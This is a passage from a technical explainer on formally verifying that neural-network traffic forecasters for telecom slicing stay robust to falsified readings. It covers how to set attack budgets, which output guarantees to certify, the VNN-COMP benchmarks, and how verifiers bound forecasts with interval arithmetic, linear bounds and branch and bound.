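The shared changes make no difference to a certificate about a single forecast, because any combination of changes within one window is still possible. They do matter for a certificate about several forecasts together. Suppose the small forecaster receives three readings, all truly 0.6, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. It makes one reservation from x1 and x2 and the next from x2 and x3. Each reservation taken alone lies between 0.70 and 0.90, but the rise from the first to the second can be at most 0.10. A rise of 0.20 would require x2 to be 0.5 in the first forecast and 0.7 in the second. A fall of 0.20 remains possible, with readings of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. An operator whose equipment copes badly with sudden increases could therefore prove a stronger guarantee by certifying the two forecasts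 together.

### A limited number of stations

An attacker is unlikely to reach every station, so Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, limit both the size of the change and the number of affected places. Let m_i be the largest change at station i during the window. Then

m_i ≤ ε for every station, and m_i > 0 for at most η stations.

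A small η can still allow large forecast errors. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with road sensors, altering 10% of the locations raised the mean absolute error from 1.975 to 6.13. On mobile traffic, Moghadas Gholian and colleagues found that changing only the most influential station in a neighbourhood did more damage than standard attacks that had access to the model's weights. This is partly because those standard attacks were weak. The best possible attack on all stations, under the same per-station limit, would do at least as much damage as the single-station attack, because it could leave every other station unchanged.

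The operator does not know which stations an attacker will choose, so the certificate has to hold for every choice. With 470 stations there are 470 ways to choose one, 110,215 ways to choose two and about 17 million ways to choose three. An operator can avoid checking them separately by proving the property for a somewhat larger set:

m_i ≤ ε for every station, and m_1 + … + m_470 ≤ ηε.

This is a total budget spread over stations. It is the smallest convex set that contains every permitted choice of η stations. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, which makes bounds much easier to compute.) However, the set also includes small changes at many stations at once, so a proof may fail because of an attack that the original limit excluded.

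Liu and colleagues also prove a general bound for their kind of model, a network that passes information between neighbouring places:

(change in output)² ≤ (λβC)^(2L) · ε² · η.

Here λ bounds the network's weights, β depends on its activation function, C is the largest number of neighbours of any place and L is the number of layers. The bound on the output change is proportional to ε and to the square root of η, so halving ε, the permitted change, lowers the bound as much as cutting η, the number of stations, to a quarter. The bound is usually too large to be useful. With λ = β = 1, five neighbours, three layers, ε = 0.05 and η = 10, it is about 20 on a scale where the peak load is 1.

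### Where to centre the set

In a test on recorded traffic, the operator treats the recording as true and checks the false versions that permitted changes could produce. In operation, the observed readings may already be false, and the operator does not know the true ones. The operator therefore needs to consider every true window that a permitted change could have turned into the observed one.

If readings can move equally far in both directions, the two sets have the same shape, because the true reading is within ε of the observed one whenever the observed one is within ε of the true one. Suppose the small forecaster receives 0.6 and 0.6, and the newest reading may be wrong by 0.1 either way. The true reading then lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the model would have reserved between 0.70 and 0.85 if it had received that reading. It actually reserved 0.80, so a false reading can have lowered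 the reservation by at most 0.05 or raised it by at most 0.10.

An operator who starts from an observed reading has to reverse a one-sided set. If an attacker may have added up to 0.1, an observed 0.6 means a true reading between 0.5 and 0.6, and the correct range of reservations is 0.70 to 0.80. An operator who forgot to reverse the set would examine readings from 0.6 to 0.7 and get 0.80 to 0.85, a range that contains the undisturbed reservation only if nobody added any traffic.

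Relative limits need a similar correction. If the attacker can change a true reading by up to 10%, an observed 0.6 could have come from anything between 0.6/1.1 = 0.545 and 0.6/0.9 = 0.667. Taking 10% on either side of the observed value would give 0.54 to 0.66 and miss the highest possible true loads. With false zeros, an observed zero could have come from any load, so the reversed set is too large to be useful. An operator who sees a zero from a busy cell at noon should treat the reading as missing.

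Recorded traffic may contain errors. If the recorded readings could be wrong by up to ε, a test that must cover changes of up to ε to the true readings needs a box extending 2ε either side of the recorded ones.

### How large ε should be

Published values of ε are hard to compare because researchers measure them against different quantities. For example, a cell's load might range from 0.5 to 10 Gbit/s, average 3 Gbit/s and currently be 1 Gbit/s. A 10% change would then be 1 Gbit/s relative to the peak (as Miermont and colleagues describe their ε), 0.95 Gbit/s relative to the range (Ilbert and colleagues), 0.3 Gbit/s relative to the average (Moghadas Gholian and colleagues) or 0.1 Gbit/s relative to the current load (Su and colleagues).

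For an attack that uses devices, the operator can calculate ε from the number of devices and their speed, and the total budget B from their data allowance. Suppose 50 phones each sustain 20 Mbit/s. Together they add 1 Gbit/s, or 0.1 of a 10 Gbit/s peak. Each phone transfers 1.5 GB in ten minutes, so a monthly allowance of 100 GB lasts about eleven hours.

Krentsel and colleagues estimated measurement error in a production network with roughly a hundred routers by comparing measurements that should agree, over five-minute periods during two weeks. The byte counters at the two ends of a link differed by less than 4% for 95% of links. Loads calculated from the reported demand were less reliable, differing from the measured load by up to 5.6% on three quarters of links and by up to 15.3% on 95% of them. Route changes during data collection caused part of that gap. A certificate could therefore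 use a smaller ε for a forecaster that reads link counters than for one that relies on demand estimates. Radio cells may have different errors, so a mobile operator would need to repeat the comparison on its own equipment.

A limit that holds for 95% of readings is too small for a box that must contain all of them. If each of DeepCog's 2,820 readings had a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, about 141 would exceed it in an average window, and the certificate would almost never apply. To guarantee that the whole window stays inside the box 95% of the time, without assuming anything about how errors occur together, the operator needs a limit that each reading has less than about a 1 in 56,000 chance of exceeding. Alternatively, the specification could allow a limited number of readings to be badly wrong, much as η does for stations.

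Anand and Pappas argue that a fixed ε is arbitrary and that real attackers are limited by the risk of detection. In their model, a detector calculates a score from the received value and, in its general form, earlier predictions of that value. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold δ. The attacker may send anything that doesn't increase the rate of alarms. If the score is the distance between the received value and its prediction, an attacker who wants to avoid every alarm must stay within δ of the prediction.

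The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. With 470 stations and a reading every five minutes, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 1,350 false alarms a day, so the operator would have to choose a much higher threshold. Irregular traffic raises the threshold further. *msData* (Khanal, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a 5G test network taken every millisecond, which show sharp spikes in the download rate of a stationary device streaming video. Extreme values came in clusters, and the spread of the data changed over time. Five-minute averages are smoother, but a threshold based on a calm period could still cause a burst of alarms in a busy one. These spikes are real traffic, not measurement errors, so they are a reason to raise δ but not to add the same amount to an ε meant for faulty counters.

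A detection limit has two weaknesses as an input specification. First, it may not limit the size of the change. Anand and Pappas describe an attack on a linear version of their forecaster that makes its internal values keep growing while the detector's score stays small. Second, some detectors miss certain attacks. The system that Krentsel and colleagues built compares reported demand with counters throughout the network, and in simulations it caught every demand error of 5% or more. But traffic from an attacker's phones is real, so every counter on its path would match the reported demand. A limit derived from such a check applies to faults and falsified reports, and the operator needs a separate limit for traffic from devices an attacker controls.

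If ε is too small, the certificate doesn't cover real attacks, and if it is too large, the guarantee is too weak to use. For the small forecaster with both readings at 0.6, the lowest possible reservation is 0.8 − ε. At ε = 0.2 this equals the current load, and beyond that the certificate can't rule out a shortage even if demand stays the same. At ε = 0.4, the largest value that Ilbert and colleagues used, the guaranteed reservation would cover only two thirds of the load. The box would also contain windows in which traffic swings between 0.2 and 1.0 from one reading to the next. Training the model to withstand such windows may make it less accurate on ordinary days, as happened with adversarial training in Milan.

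Instead of choosing ε in advance, an operator can find the largest value at which the requirement still holds. If the small forecaster must always reserve at least 0.70, this value is 0.10, which corresponds to the 50 phones in the example above. To lower the readings by that amount, the attacker would have to keep all 50 transmitting beforehand and then switch them off, and their data allowance would run out after eleven hours. The operator's security staff can judge whether that threat is realistic more easily than whether ε should be 0.10.

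## What a certificate should guarantee about the forecast

The output specification for an image classifier is easy to choose. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, under which a network is locally robust at an image if it assigns the same label to every image within a distance ε. A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the label should not change.

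A traffic forecast has no such natural property, because it is a number that should change when the load changes. The operator has to choose a condition to certify, and at least five are plausible. In the table, x is the true window, x′ is any window in the permitted set S(x), and d is the demand that arrives. The last two columns apply each condition to the small forecaster from the earlier sections, y = 0.2 + x2 − 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1), and to a model that always reserves 0.5. Both true readings are 0.6, each may change by up to 0.1, and the demand is 0.68.

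| Property | Condition | Small forecaster | Constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded deviation | \|f(x′) − f(x)\| ≤ κ | holds from κ = 0.10 | holds even at κ = 0 |
| Floor | f(x′) ≥ c | holds up to c = 0.70 | holds up to c = 0.50 |
| Monotonicity | if u ≤ v in every reading, then f(u) ≤ f(v) | holds | holds |
| If-then range | if all readings lie in [a, b], then f lies in [l, h] | readings of 0.5 to 0.7 give 0.70 to 0.90 | always 0.50 |
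| Cost bound (α-OMC, α = 1, δ = 0.1) | cost of f(x′) − d is at most K | holds from K = 0.80 | holds from K = 1.018 |

### Limiting the change in the forecast

For a forecaster, the closest equivalent of an unchanged label is a limit on how far the forecast can move when the input is altered. The constant model meets any such limit perfectly, yet it leaves customers short of capacity whenever demand exceeds half of the peak. Such a certificate is therefore useful only with evidence that the model forecasts well on unaltered traffic.

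A strict limit can also rule out good forecasting. Suppose an operator proves that, for every window, changes of up to 0.1 in all readings move the forecast by at most 0.02. Going from a steady load of 0.2 to one of 0.8 takes six steps of 0.1, and each step can raise the forecast by at most 0.02. The forecast therefore rises by at most 0.12 while the load rises by 0.6. An operator who reserves capacity from this forecast must reserve too much at night or too little in the evening.

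The same argument applies to any forecaster that follows a steady load one for one. If every reading changes by ε, its forecast must change by about ε. An operator who requires κ < ε at every load level therefore rules out any model that follows the traffic. The small forecaster has κ = ε, so against changes to the whole window it is as stable as a forecaster that follows the load can be. κ can be smaller only when the attacker can reach only some of the readings and the model can rely on the others.

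An operator who worries only about shortages can use the one-sided condition f(x) − f(x′) ≤ κ, but this condition does not limit how much an attacker can inflate the reservation.

### Guaranteeing a minimum reservation

A floor is closer to what an SLA requires. If the floor is a fixed number, however, the operator can enforce it without any proof, since one line of code can replace every forecast below 0.70 with 0.70. A floor that depends on the true load is harder to enforce, because the attacker may have hidden that load. Let x_t be the true newest reading and r the headroom that the operator wants above it. The condition is then

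f(x′) ≥ x_t + r for every x′ in S(x).

When both readings may be wrong by up to ε, the small forecaster's guaranteed headroom is 0.2 − ε if the load is steady or falling, and 0.2 − ε − 0.5·(x2 − x1) if the load has just risen. At ε = 0.1, the guaranteed headroom is 0.1 for a steady load and zero after a rise of 0.2. The guarantee is weakest while the load is climbing, when demand may well climb further.

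The operator could instead add ε to every observed load and always reserve at least r more than the result. This works with any model, but it may enlarge the reservation in every interval, including the many without an attack. A proof of the condition above shows that the model's own margin is already large enough.

### Monotonicity and if-then ranges

Monotonicity means that more load never lowers the reservation. If a forecaster is monotonic, its lowest forecast in a box occurs where every reading is lowest, so running the model once at that point gives the exact floor. For the small forecaster, that run uses readings of 0.5 and 0.5 and returns 0.70.

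The small forecaster is monotone because it subtracts only half of any rise. If it subtracted one and a half times the rise, raising the newest reading from 0.6 to 0.7 would lower the reservation from 0.80 to 0.75, and an attacker could cause a shortage by switching phones on.

Monotonicity in every input may be too strict a requirement for a model that takes readings from many cells. *Multivariate, Multi-step, and Spatiotemporal Traffic Prediction for NextG Network Slicing* points out that traffic in a neighbouring cell can affect a cell's own traffic when users move between the two. A rise in the neighbouring cell may mean that many users have just moved there, and a good forecaster should then reserve less for the cell they left. Requiring monotonicity only in the cell's own readings avoids this conflict, but the single-run shortcut then no longer covers changes in the neighbouring cells.

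The property compares two windows, so the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once. The standard language for writing specifications could not express this directly until its second version came out in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The first version also had trouble expressing conditions that relate the output to the input, such as the headroom condition when x_t varies. One group in the competition worked around this by adding connections that copy the network's inputs into its output.

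An if-then range does not depend on a particular true window, so the operator can prove it once, before the model goes into service. However, wide input ranges give wide output ranges. If the readings are between 0.3 and 0.9, for example, the small forecaster can reserve anything from 0.5 to 1.1. Splitting the inputs into narrow bands gives tighter output ranges, but six readings with ten bands each make a million cases.

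### Limiting the operating cost

The remaining candidate limits what the forecast costs the operator, and it can contradict the floor. Suppose again that demand is 0.68. Without an attack, the small forecaster reserves 0.80, which leaves a surplus of 0.12. With α = 1 and δ = 0.1, the α-OMC cost is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. The worst permitted attack lowers the reservation to 0.70 and the surplus to 0.02. That surplus is in the steep transition of the cost curve, so the cost rises to 1 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.80.

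The certified floor of 0.70 therefore rules out an SLA violation in this interval, but the cost rises to forty times its normal value. The model would satisfy an operator who required a floor of 0.68 but not one who required a cost of at most 0.5.

Both requirements limit the forecast to a range once the demand is known. A cost of at most K, with K below α, means that

d + δ(α − K) ≤ f(x′) ≤ d + K + δα.

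For K = 0.5 and d = 0.68, the forecast must lie between 0.73 and 1.28, so the two operators disagree about reservations between 0.68 and 0.73, which cover the demand but leave little spare capacity.

The disagreement comes from the slope that Bega and colleagues added to make training possible. Under their ideal cost, with γ = 1, the attack would save the operator money, since the surplus falls from 0.12 to 0.02. An operator who wants a guarantee about money should therefore certify the costs in the contract. The training loss is still useful as a warning, because the same attack would have caused a shortage if demand had been 0.71.

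A verifier does not need special methods for this cost. With z = f(x′) − d, α = 1 and δ = 0.1, α-OMC equals

1 − 0.1z − 9.9·max(0, z) + 11·max(0, z − 0.1).

The operator can attach these to the end of the forecaster as two more ReLU units, with the demand as an additional input. The verifier then bounds the output of the enlarged network.

Ladner and colleagues describe a similar set of tests for electricity grids, in which a neural network receives the electrical load and predicts how to run the generators. A second part of the network calculates how far this plan violates the grid's limits, such as the maximum flow on a line. The verifier must prove that the worst violation stays within a tolerance when the load readings change. The proposers of the tests adjusted the size of the changes and the tolerance by checking whether a simple attack could easily break this property. These values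 therefore make good test problems, but they do not show how large a violation a grid can withstand.

### The demand that has not arrived

A proof about shortages or cost needs a value for the demand d, which is still unknown when the forecast is made. The operator can assume that d lies between d_low and d_high and require the condition to hold for every demand in that range. To keep the ideal cost at or below K, with K smaller than the fee, the forecast must then be at least d_high and at most d_low + K. No such forecast exists if the range is wider than K. For example, if demand may be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.80, no forecaster can guarantee a cost below 0.25, however robust it is.

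Another option is to assume that demand can exceed the true newest load by at most r before the next reservation. With r = 0.1 and a load of 0.6, demand is at most 0.70, which the small forecaster's floor covers. A demand of 0.72 would break the assumption and cause a shortage under attack, although the certificate would still be mathematically correct. The value of r has to come from traffic records, because a limit on customer demand can't be proved from the forecaster's weights.

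An operator can test the certified floor afterwards against recorded traffic. Researchers who certify image classifiers report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose label a verifier proves cannot change. One network in the competition report labels 83.54% of small photographs correctly but has a certified accuracy of only 66.04%. The equivalent for a forecaster would be the share of recorded intervals in which the certified floor covered the demand that followed. A model that always reserved the whole peak would score close to 100%, so the operator would also have to report the surplus.

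Such a count is directly relevant under a contract that penalises each interval with too little capacity. If certified floors covered demand in 140 of a day's 144 ten-minute intervals, no permitted attack could have caused shortages in more than four intervals that day.

### Properties written for databases and aircraft parts

NN4Sys, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, contains 194 problems for eleven networks that perform tasks inside computer systems. Two networks predict where a record sits in a database, four estimate how many records a query will return, and five choose the bit rate of a video. The specifications for predicting a record's position pair each interval of inputs with an interval that must contain the output. This limits the prediction error directly, which is possible because the proposers can look up each record's position in the existing database. A traffic forecaster's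 operator has nothing comparable to look up. The specifications for the other two tasks limit the error and also require monotonicity.

Collins Aerospace, an aviation company, proposed the tests that most resemble traffic forecasting. Its three convolutional networks read a window of sensor measurements from a mechanical component and predict the component's remaining useful life. They have 400 to 800 inputs, compared with 2,820 in DeepCog. The 62 problems use three kinds of property:

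- Robustness: 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, and the prediction must remain stable.
- Monotonicity: inputs shift by 5% to 20% in one direction, and the prediction must move the expected way.
- If-then: inputs stay within given ranges, and the prediction must lie in an expected range.

All three would carry over to a traffic forecaster without new mathematics. The robustness problems are narrow by telecom standards, since even 16 of 400 inputs is only 4% of the window, and the outages described earlier could falsify far more. The competition also scores verifiers on how many problems they settle and gives equal credit for finding a violation and proving a property, so a high score is not evidence that the networks are safe.

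### Proofs about learned network controllers

Some of the most detailed results for computer networks concern programs that make decisions, where the condition is again that the label stays unchanged. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (INFOCOM 2021), studied Pensieve, a neural network that picks one of six bit rates for the next few seconds of a video. Its 25 inputs include recent throughput, recent latency and the amount of video already in the buffer. They calculated the smallest change an attacker would have to make to the inputs to alter a decision. The table gives this change as a share of each input's possible range.

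| Inputs the attacker can change | Clear-cut case | Uncertain case |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.081 | 0.042 |
| Throughput and latency, all recent values | 0.200 | 0.062 |
| Throughput and latency, newest values only | 0.342 | 0.104 |
| Buffer only | 0.335 | 0.140 |

The clear-cut case is artificial, with constant throughput, and the uncertain case comes from test data in which Pensieve gave several bit rates a high probability. In both cases, an attacker who cannot alter past measurements needs a change about 1.7 times as large as one who can. For a traffic forecaster, the equivalent number is the smallest change that pushes the reservation below the required level.

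Dethise and colleagues also asked whether a decision survives if some inputs take arbitrary values, as they might after a fault. Wrong sizes for the upcoming video segments never changed either decision, while wrong throughput values could change both. One question about latency remained unresolved after an hour of computation. The same check is easy to run on the small forecaster. When the true readings are 0.6, the reservation can fall to 0.50 if the previous reading can be anything from 0 to 1, and to 0.20 if the newest reading can. Losing either reading can therefore cause a shortage, so the operator then needs another source of information.

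A proof can also show that a model has a fault. Earlier researchers had noticed, in a limited set of recordings, that Pensieve rarely chose 1,200 kbit/s. Dethise and colleagues proved that this rate is never the most probable choice when the last four throughput measurements are all exactly 1,200 kbit/s, whatever the other inputs are. Pensieve still uses it occasionally because it picks rates at random according to their probabilities.

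All these properties concern single decisions. Eliyahu, Kazak, Katz and Schapira studied sequences of decisions in 2021 with a tool called whiRL. They found that Aurora, a learned program that sets how fast a computer sends data, could keep lowering its rate to the minimum and stay there in excellent network conditions, according to *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024). A single reduction might be harmless, so a condition on one output can miss this failure.

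Forecasters could have a similar problem, because when a slice runs short of capacity, the network may record only the traffic it carried, which is less than customers wanted. The next forecast then starts from a reading that is too low. To rule out a cycle in which forecasts and reservations keep falling, the operator would need a condition on several successive reservations and a model of how each one affects the next reading.

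### Deriving specifications from older algorithms

Writing specifications by hand takes expertise, and the results may not cover the situations that matter. Chaudhary and colleagues tested the bit-rate and congestion specifications from the 2023 verification competition against the recorded behaviour of established algorithms. The specifications covered none of the recorded situations.

Their own method, SpecTRA, derives specifications from algorithms that engineers already trust. It has four steps:

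1. Record the inputs and decisions of two established algorithms.
2. Divide the space of possible inputs into small regions, and keep those in which both algorithms have enough recordings and some decisions never occur.
3. Group neighbouring regions with similar decisions, and draw a box around each group.
4. Require the neural network to choose one of the recorded decisions for every input in the box.

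This produced 30 specifications for Pensieve in less than 30 seconds. One requires Pensieve to choose one of the two lowest bit rates when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and recent downloads have been slow. Chaudhary and colleagues then ran a leading verifier for up to ten minutes on each specification. For the version of Pensieve with the original design, the verifier proved 2, found violations of 22 and ran out of time on 6. The same network had satisfied the specifications in 97% of the situations they covered in the test recordings. A network can therefore satisfy its specifications in nearly every recorded case even when most of them are each violated by some permitted input.

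Not every violation shows that Pensieve is faulty. The specifications restrict only some of the inputs, and the verifier could set the others to any value within their recorded ranges, including combinations that may never occur. One of the two trusted algorithms also violated the specifications in 13% of the situations they covered. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore treat the specifications as guidance.

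An operator could apply the method to traffic by recording the decisions of an older rule, such as last week's load at the same hour plus a margin. SpecTRA needs a finite list of decisions, so the operator would first have to divide capacity into bands. The derived rules would also penalise the new forecaster wherever it correctly departs from the old one, even though the operator presumably switched to get better forecasts.

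### When a counterexample is not a failure

A verifier can find an input that breaks the written condition even though an expert would see nothing wrong with the network's output. Afzal and colleagues call this a false positive and measured how often it happens with images. In one of their examples, a handwritten 0 is altered until it also resembles a 6, and the network classifies it as a 6. They inspected the counterexamples for two networks and counted 79 false positives among 695 for a digit classifier (11%, although the paper gives 12.86%) and 35 among 615 for an object classifier (6%).

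The same objection applies to bounded deviation for forecasts. If both readings fall from 0.6 to 0.5, the small forecaster lowers its reservation from 0.80 to 0.70, which violates the bound when κ = 0.05. But if the traffic really has fallen, 0.70 is the right answer, and the model cannot distinguish a real fall from a false one.

Afzal and colleagues reduced the problem by accepting every label that enough other networks gave to the original image. The equivalent for traffic would be to run several forecasters on the true window and require f(x′) to be at least the lowest of their forecasts. This allows for reasonable differences between the forecasters, but it also accepts any error they all share.

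The objection is weaker when an attacker chose the readings. Suppose the two readings are 0.5 while the true load is still 0.6, the model forecasts 0.70, and demand then reaches 0.75. The customers have too little capacity, even though an expert may consider the forecast a sensible response to the readings. For an operator with an SLA, whether a counterexample counts as a failure depends on the demand, however sensible the forecast looked.

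### Certificates for telecom forecasters

No research group appears to have published a certificate for a telecom traffic forecaster as of October 2026, although one may exist under another name or inside a company. The attack studies by Miermont et al. and Moghadas Gholian et al. do not contain one.

Work on neighbouring parts of the network comes close to filling this gap but does not fill it. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, study an attacker who jams selected slices to mislead a learned program that divides radio capacity. They report severe SLA violations that differ from slice to slice, which suggests that one output specification will not suit every slice. *Certified Causal Attribution for Real-Time Attack Forensics in 6G Network Slicing* (2026) contains a certificate, but for a program that traces the causes of attacks. The certificate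 limits the share of false findings when an attacker misreports how heavily three resources are in use, but it does not limit any forecast or reservation.

The size of the neural networks is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models that Miermont and colleagues attacked have six inputs each, far fewer than the aircraft networks in the competition have. A verifier could probably bound their forecasts today, but the operator would still have to decide which bound to request and what to assume about demand.

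## How a verifier bounds a forecast

A verifier passes the whole input set through the network, one operation at a time, and computes limits on each result. This can be done by hand for the small forecaster y = 0.2 + x2 − 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1), where y is the reservation. Suppose the previous reading, x1 = 0.6, is correct and the newest reading, x2, can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The true range of y is then 0.70 to 0.85. The operator wants a proof that y is at least 0.68.

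### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces every number in the calculation with a range. Write d for the rise x2 − x1.

1. The rise d lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. The ReLU output max(0, d) lies between 0 and 0.1.
3. Multiplied by −0.5, it lies between −0.05 and 0.
4. The rest of the formula, 0.2 + x2, lies between 0.70 and 0.90.
5. The sum therefore lies between 0.65 and 0.90.

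This range is correct but too wide to prove the floor of 0.68. Its lower end combines x2 = 0.5 in step 4 with a rise of 0.1 in step 1, which would require x2 = 0.7. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on x2.

Splitting the input range into pieces reduces the error. If x2 is between 0.5 and 0.6, the load has not risen, so the ReLU output is 0 and the reservation is between 0.70 and 0.80. If x2 is between 0.6 and 0.7, the same five steps give a reservation between 0.75 and 0.90. Together, these results prove that the reservation is at least 0.70, which is the exact minimum, but the upper bound is still 0.90.

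This cut works well because it falls exactly where the ReLU switches on. When both readings can be wrong by 0.1, no single cut in either reading works as well. Interval arithmetic then gives a floor of 0.60, while the true floor is 0.70. If the verifier cuts the range of each reading into pieces of width w, it can prove a floor of 0.70 − w/2. A floor of 0.68 needs pieces no wider than 0.04, which repeated halving reaches with eight pieces per reading, or 64 boxes. For six readings, the same grid would have 262,144 boxes. For the 2,820 readings in a DeepCog window, the number of boxes has more than 2,500 digits. A good verifier reduces this number by cutting only where the bounds are too loose, but not enough to make it manageable.

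### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each result depends on the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that never lies below it and one that never lies above it. For d between −0.1 and 0.1, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

max(0, d) ≤ 0.5d + 0.05.

In general, if d lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(d − l)/(u − l).

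The forecaster subtracts the ReLU output, so the reservation is lowest when that output is highest. For a floor, the verifier therefore inserts the upper line. With d = x2 − 0.6, this gives

y ≥ 0.2 + x2 − 0.5·(0.5d + 0.05) = 0.325 + 0.75·x2.

The right-hand side is smallest at x2 = 0.5, where it equals 0.70. This lower bound is exact because merging the two x2 terms prevents the calculation from using two different values of x2 at once, as the interval calculation did.

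A ceiling needs a line below the ReLU. Any line s·d with a slope s between 0 and 1 will do, and the verifier can choose the slope. The result is

y ≤ 0.2 + x2 − 0.5·s·(x2 − 0.6),

which is largest at x2 = 0.7 and equals 0.90 − 0.05s there. With s = 0 the ceiling is 0.90, the same as interval arithmetic gave. With s = 1 it is 0.85, which is exact. A slope of 1 is not always best, however. For a forecaster with the formula y = 0.8 − 0.5·max(0, d), a slope of 0 gives the exact ceiling of 0.80 and a slope of 1 gives 0.85. The best slope depends on the rest of the network. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, therefore adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the final bound, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

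Linear bounds are not exact in general. If both readings can be wrong by 0.1, the rise d lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and the upper line becomes 0.5d + 0.1. The floor is then

y ≥ 0.15 + 0.75·x2 + 0.25·x1,

which equals 0.65 when both readings are 0.5. The true reservation at that point is 0.70. The load has not risen, so the ReLU output is 0, but the upper line puts it at 0.1, and half of that is the missing 0.05. In the earlier case the lowest reservation occurred at d = −0.1, where the line and the ReLU meet, so nothing was lost.

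For a range symmetric around zero, the gap in the middle is a quarter of the range's width. Doubling the permitted change in this example doubles the gap. In a network with several layers, the loosened bounds from one layer become the input ranges of the next, which widens the gaps there. Bounds therefore loosen as networks get deeper and as the permitted changes grow. A ReLU whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero adds no gap, because it either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged.

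### Splitting until the proof succeeds

A verifier can remove a ReLU's gap by considering its two states separately. If d ≤ 0, the small forecaster is y = 0.2 + x2. If d ≥ 0, it is y = 0.2 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. Both formulas give at least 0.70 when each reading is at least 0.5, so splitting this one ReLU gives the exact floor.

| Method | Only the newest reading uncertain | Both readings uncertain |
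|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Interval arithmetic, split at d = 0 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| Linear bounds, split at d = 0 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

A network with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of states. Mixed-integer programming hands all of them to a general-purpose optimisation program in a single problem. For each ReLU with output r, it introduces a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

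- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ d
- r ≤ u·a
- r ≤ d − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, these conditions give r = 0 and d ≤ 0. If a = 1, they give r = d and d ≥ 0. The solver then looks for the lowest y that satisfies all the conditions and the input specification. If it finishes, it returns the exact floor and an input that produces it. If a could also take fractional values, the last two conditions would reduce to r ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l), the upper line from the previous method. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from requiring each a to be 0 or 1, and tight values of l and u shorten the search. α,β-CROWN uses this formulation for smaller networks, with values of l and u from its linear bounds.

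For larger networks, the leading verifiers use branch and bound, which considers the two states of a ReLU separately only where it has to. A typical run has four steps:

1. Search for a counterexample with an attack. If one turns up, the property is false.
2. Compute linear bounds for the whole input set. If they satisfy the output specification, the property is proved.
3. Otherwise, divide the problem in two, either by cutting the range of one input or by fixing the state of one ReLU.
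4. Repeat the first two steps on each part. Drop the parts that are proved, and divide the others again until none is left, a counterexample appears or time runs out.

If the verifier stops early, its bounds are still valid. An operator who asked for the highest provable floor on the forecast might get a lower one that still holds.

With enough time, this procedure settles every property of a ReLU network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the verifier PyRAT by its developers, who call its bounds sound for all the networks it supports but the verifier complete only for those based on ReLUs. A curved function such as the sigmoid has no straight pieces, so splitting narrows the gap between the curve and its bounding lines without closing it.

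Two simple entrants in the 2026 competition give an idea of what bounding and splitting each contribute. SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, without any splitting. Agate, an early prototype, uses interval arithmetic and splits the input ranges. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, Agate proved 85 of the 139 properties that the best verifiers proved, and SuperSimple proved 54. On malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, Agate proved none, while SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that the winner proved. Splitting can make up for crude bounds when a forecaster has few inputs, as for a single cell, but a forecaster that reads hundreds of base stations needs the tighter linear bounds.

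In the competition's main group of tests, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Splitting explains only part of this difference, because α,β-CROWN also had a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not.

### What recurrent layers and attention add

The forecasters discussed so far read the whole window at once. A recurrent network reads it one measurement at a time and carries a summary, called the state, from each step to the next. Verification software usually unrolls the recurrent network, which for a window of 84 readings produces a network with at least 84 layers that share the same weights. Each additional reading adds an input and at least one more layer.

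A simple smoothing rule shows how badly bounds can loosen over successive steps. Let the state s move halfway towards each new reading:

new s = s + 0.5·(x − s).

Suppose the first state is known exactly and each reading can fall anywhere in a range of width 0.2. The state appears twice in the formula, so interval arithmetic multiplies the width of its range by 1.5 at every step, while the true factor is 0.5.

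| Readings processed | True width of the state's range | Width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.197 | 2.08 |

After six readings, the computed range is more than ten times too wide. Linear bound propagation gives the true width here because it combines the two appearances of s. But a real recurrent layer applies a curved function at each step, and the gap between each curve and its linear bounds carries into the following steps. A common type of recurrent forecaster, the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, also multiplies the state by a "gate" that depends on the readings. A product of two uncertain numbers is harder to bound than a sum because the effect of each number depends on the other's value.

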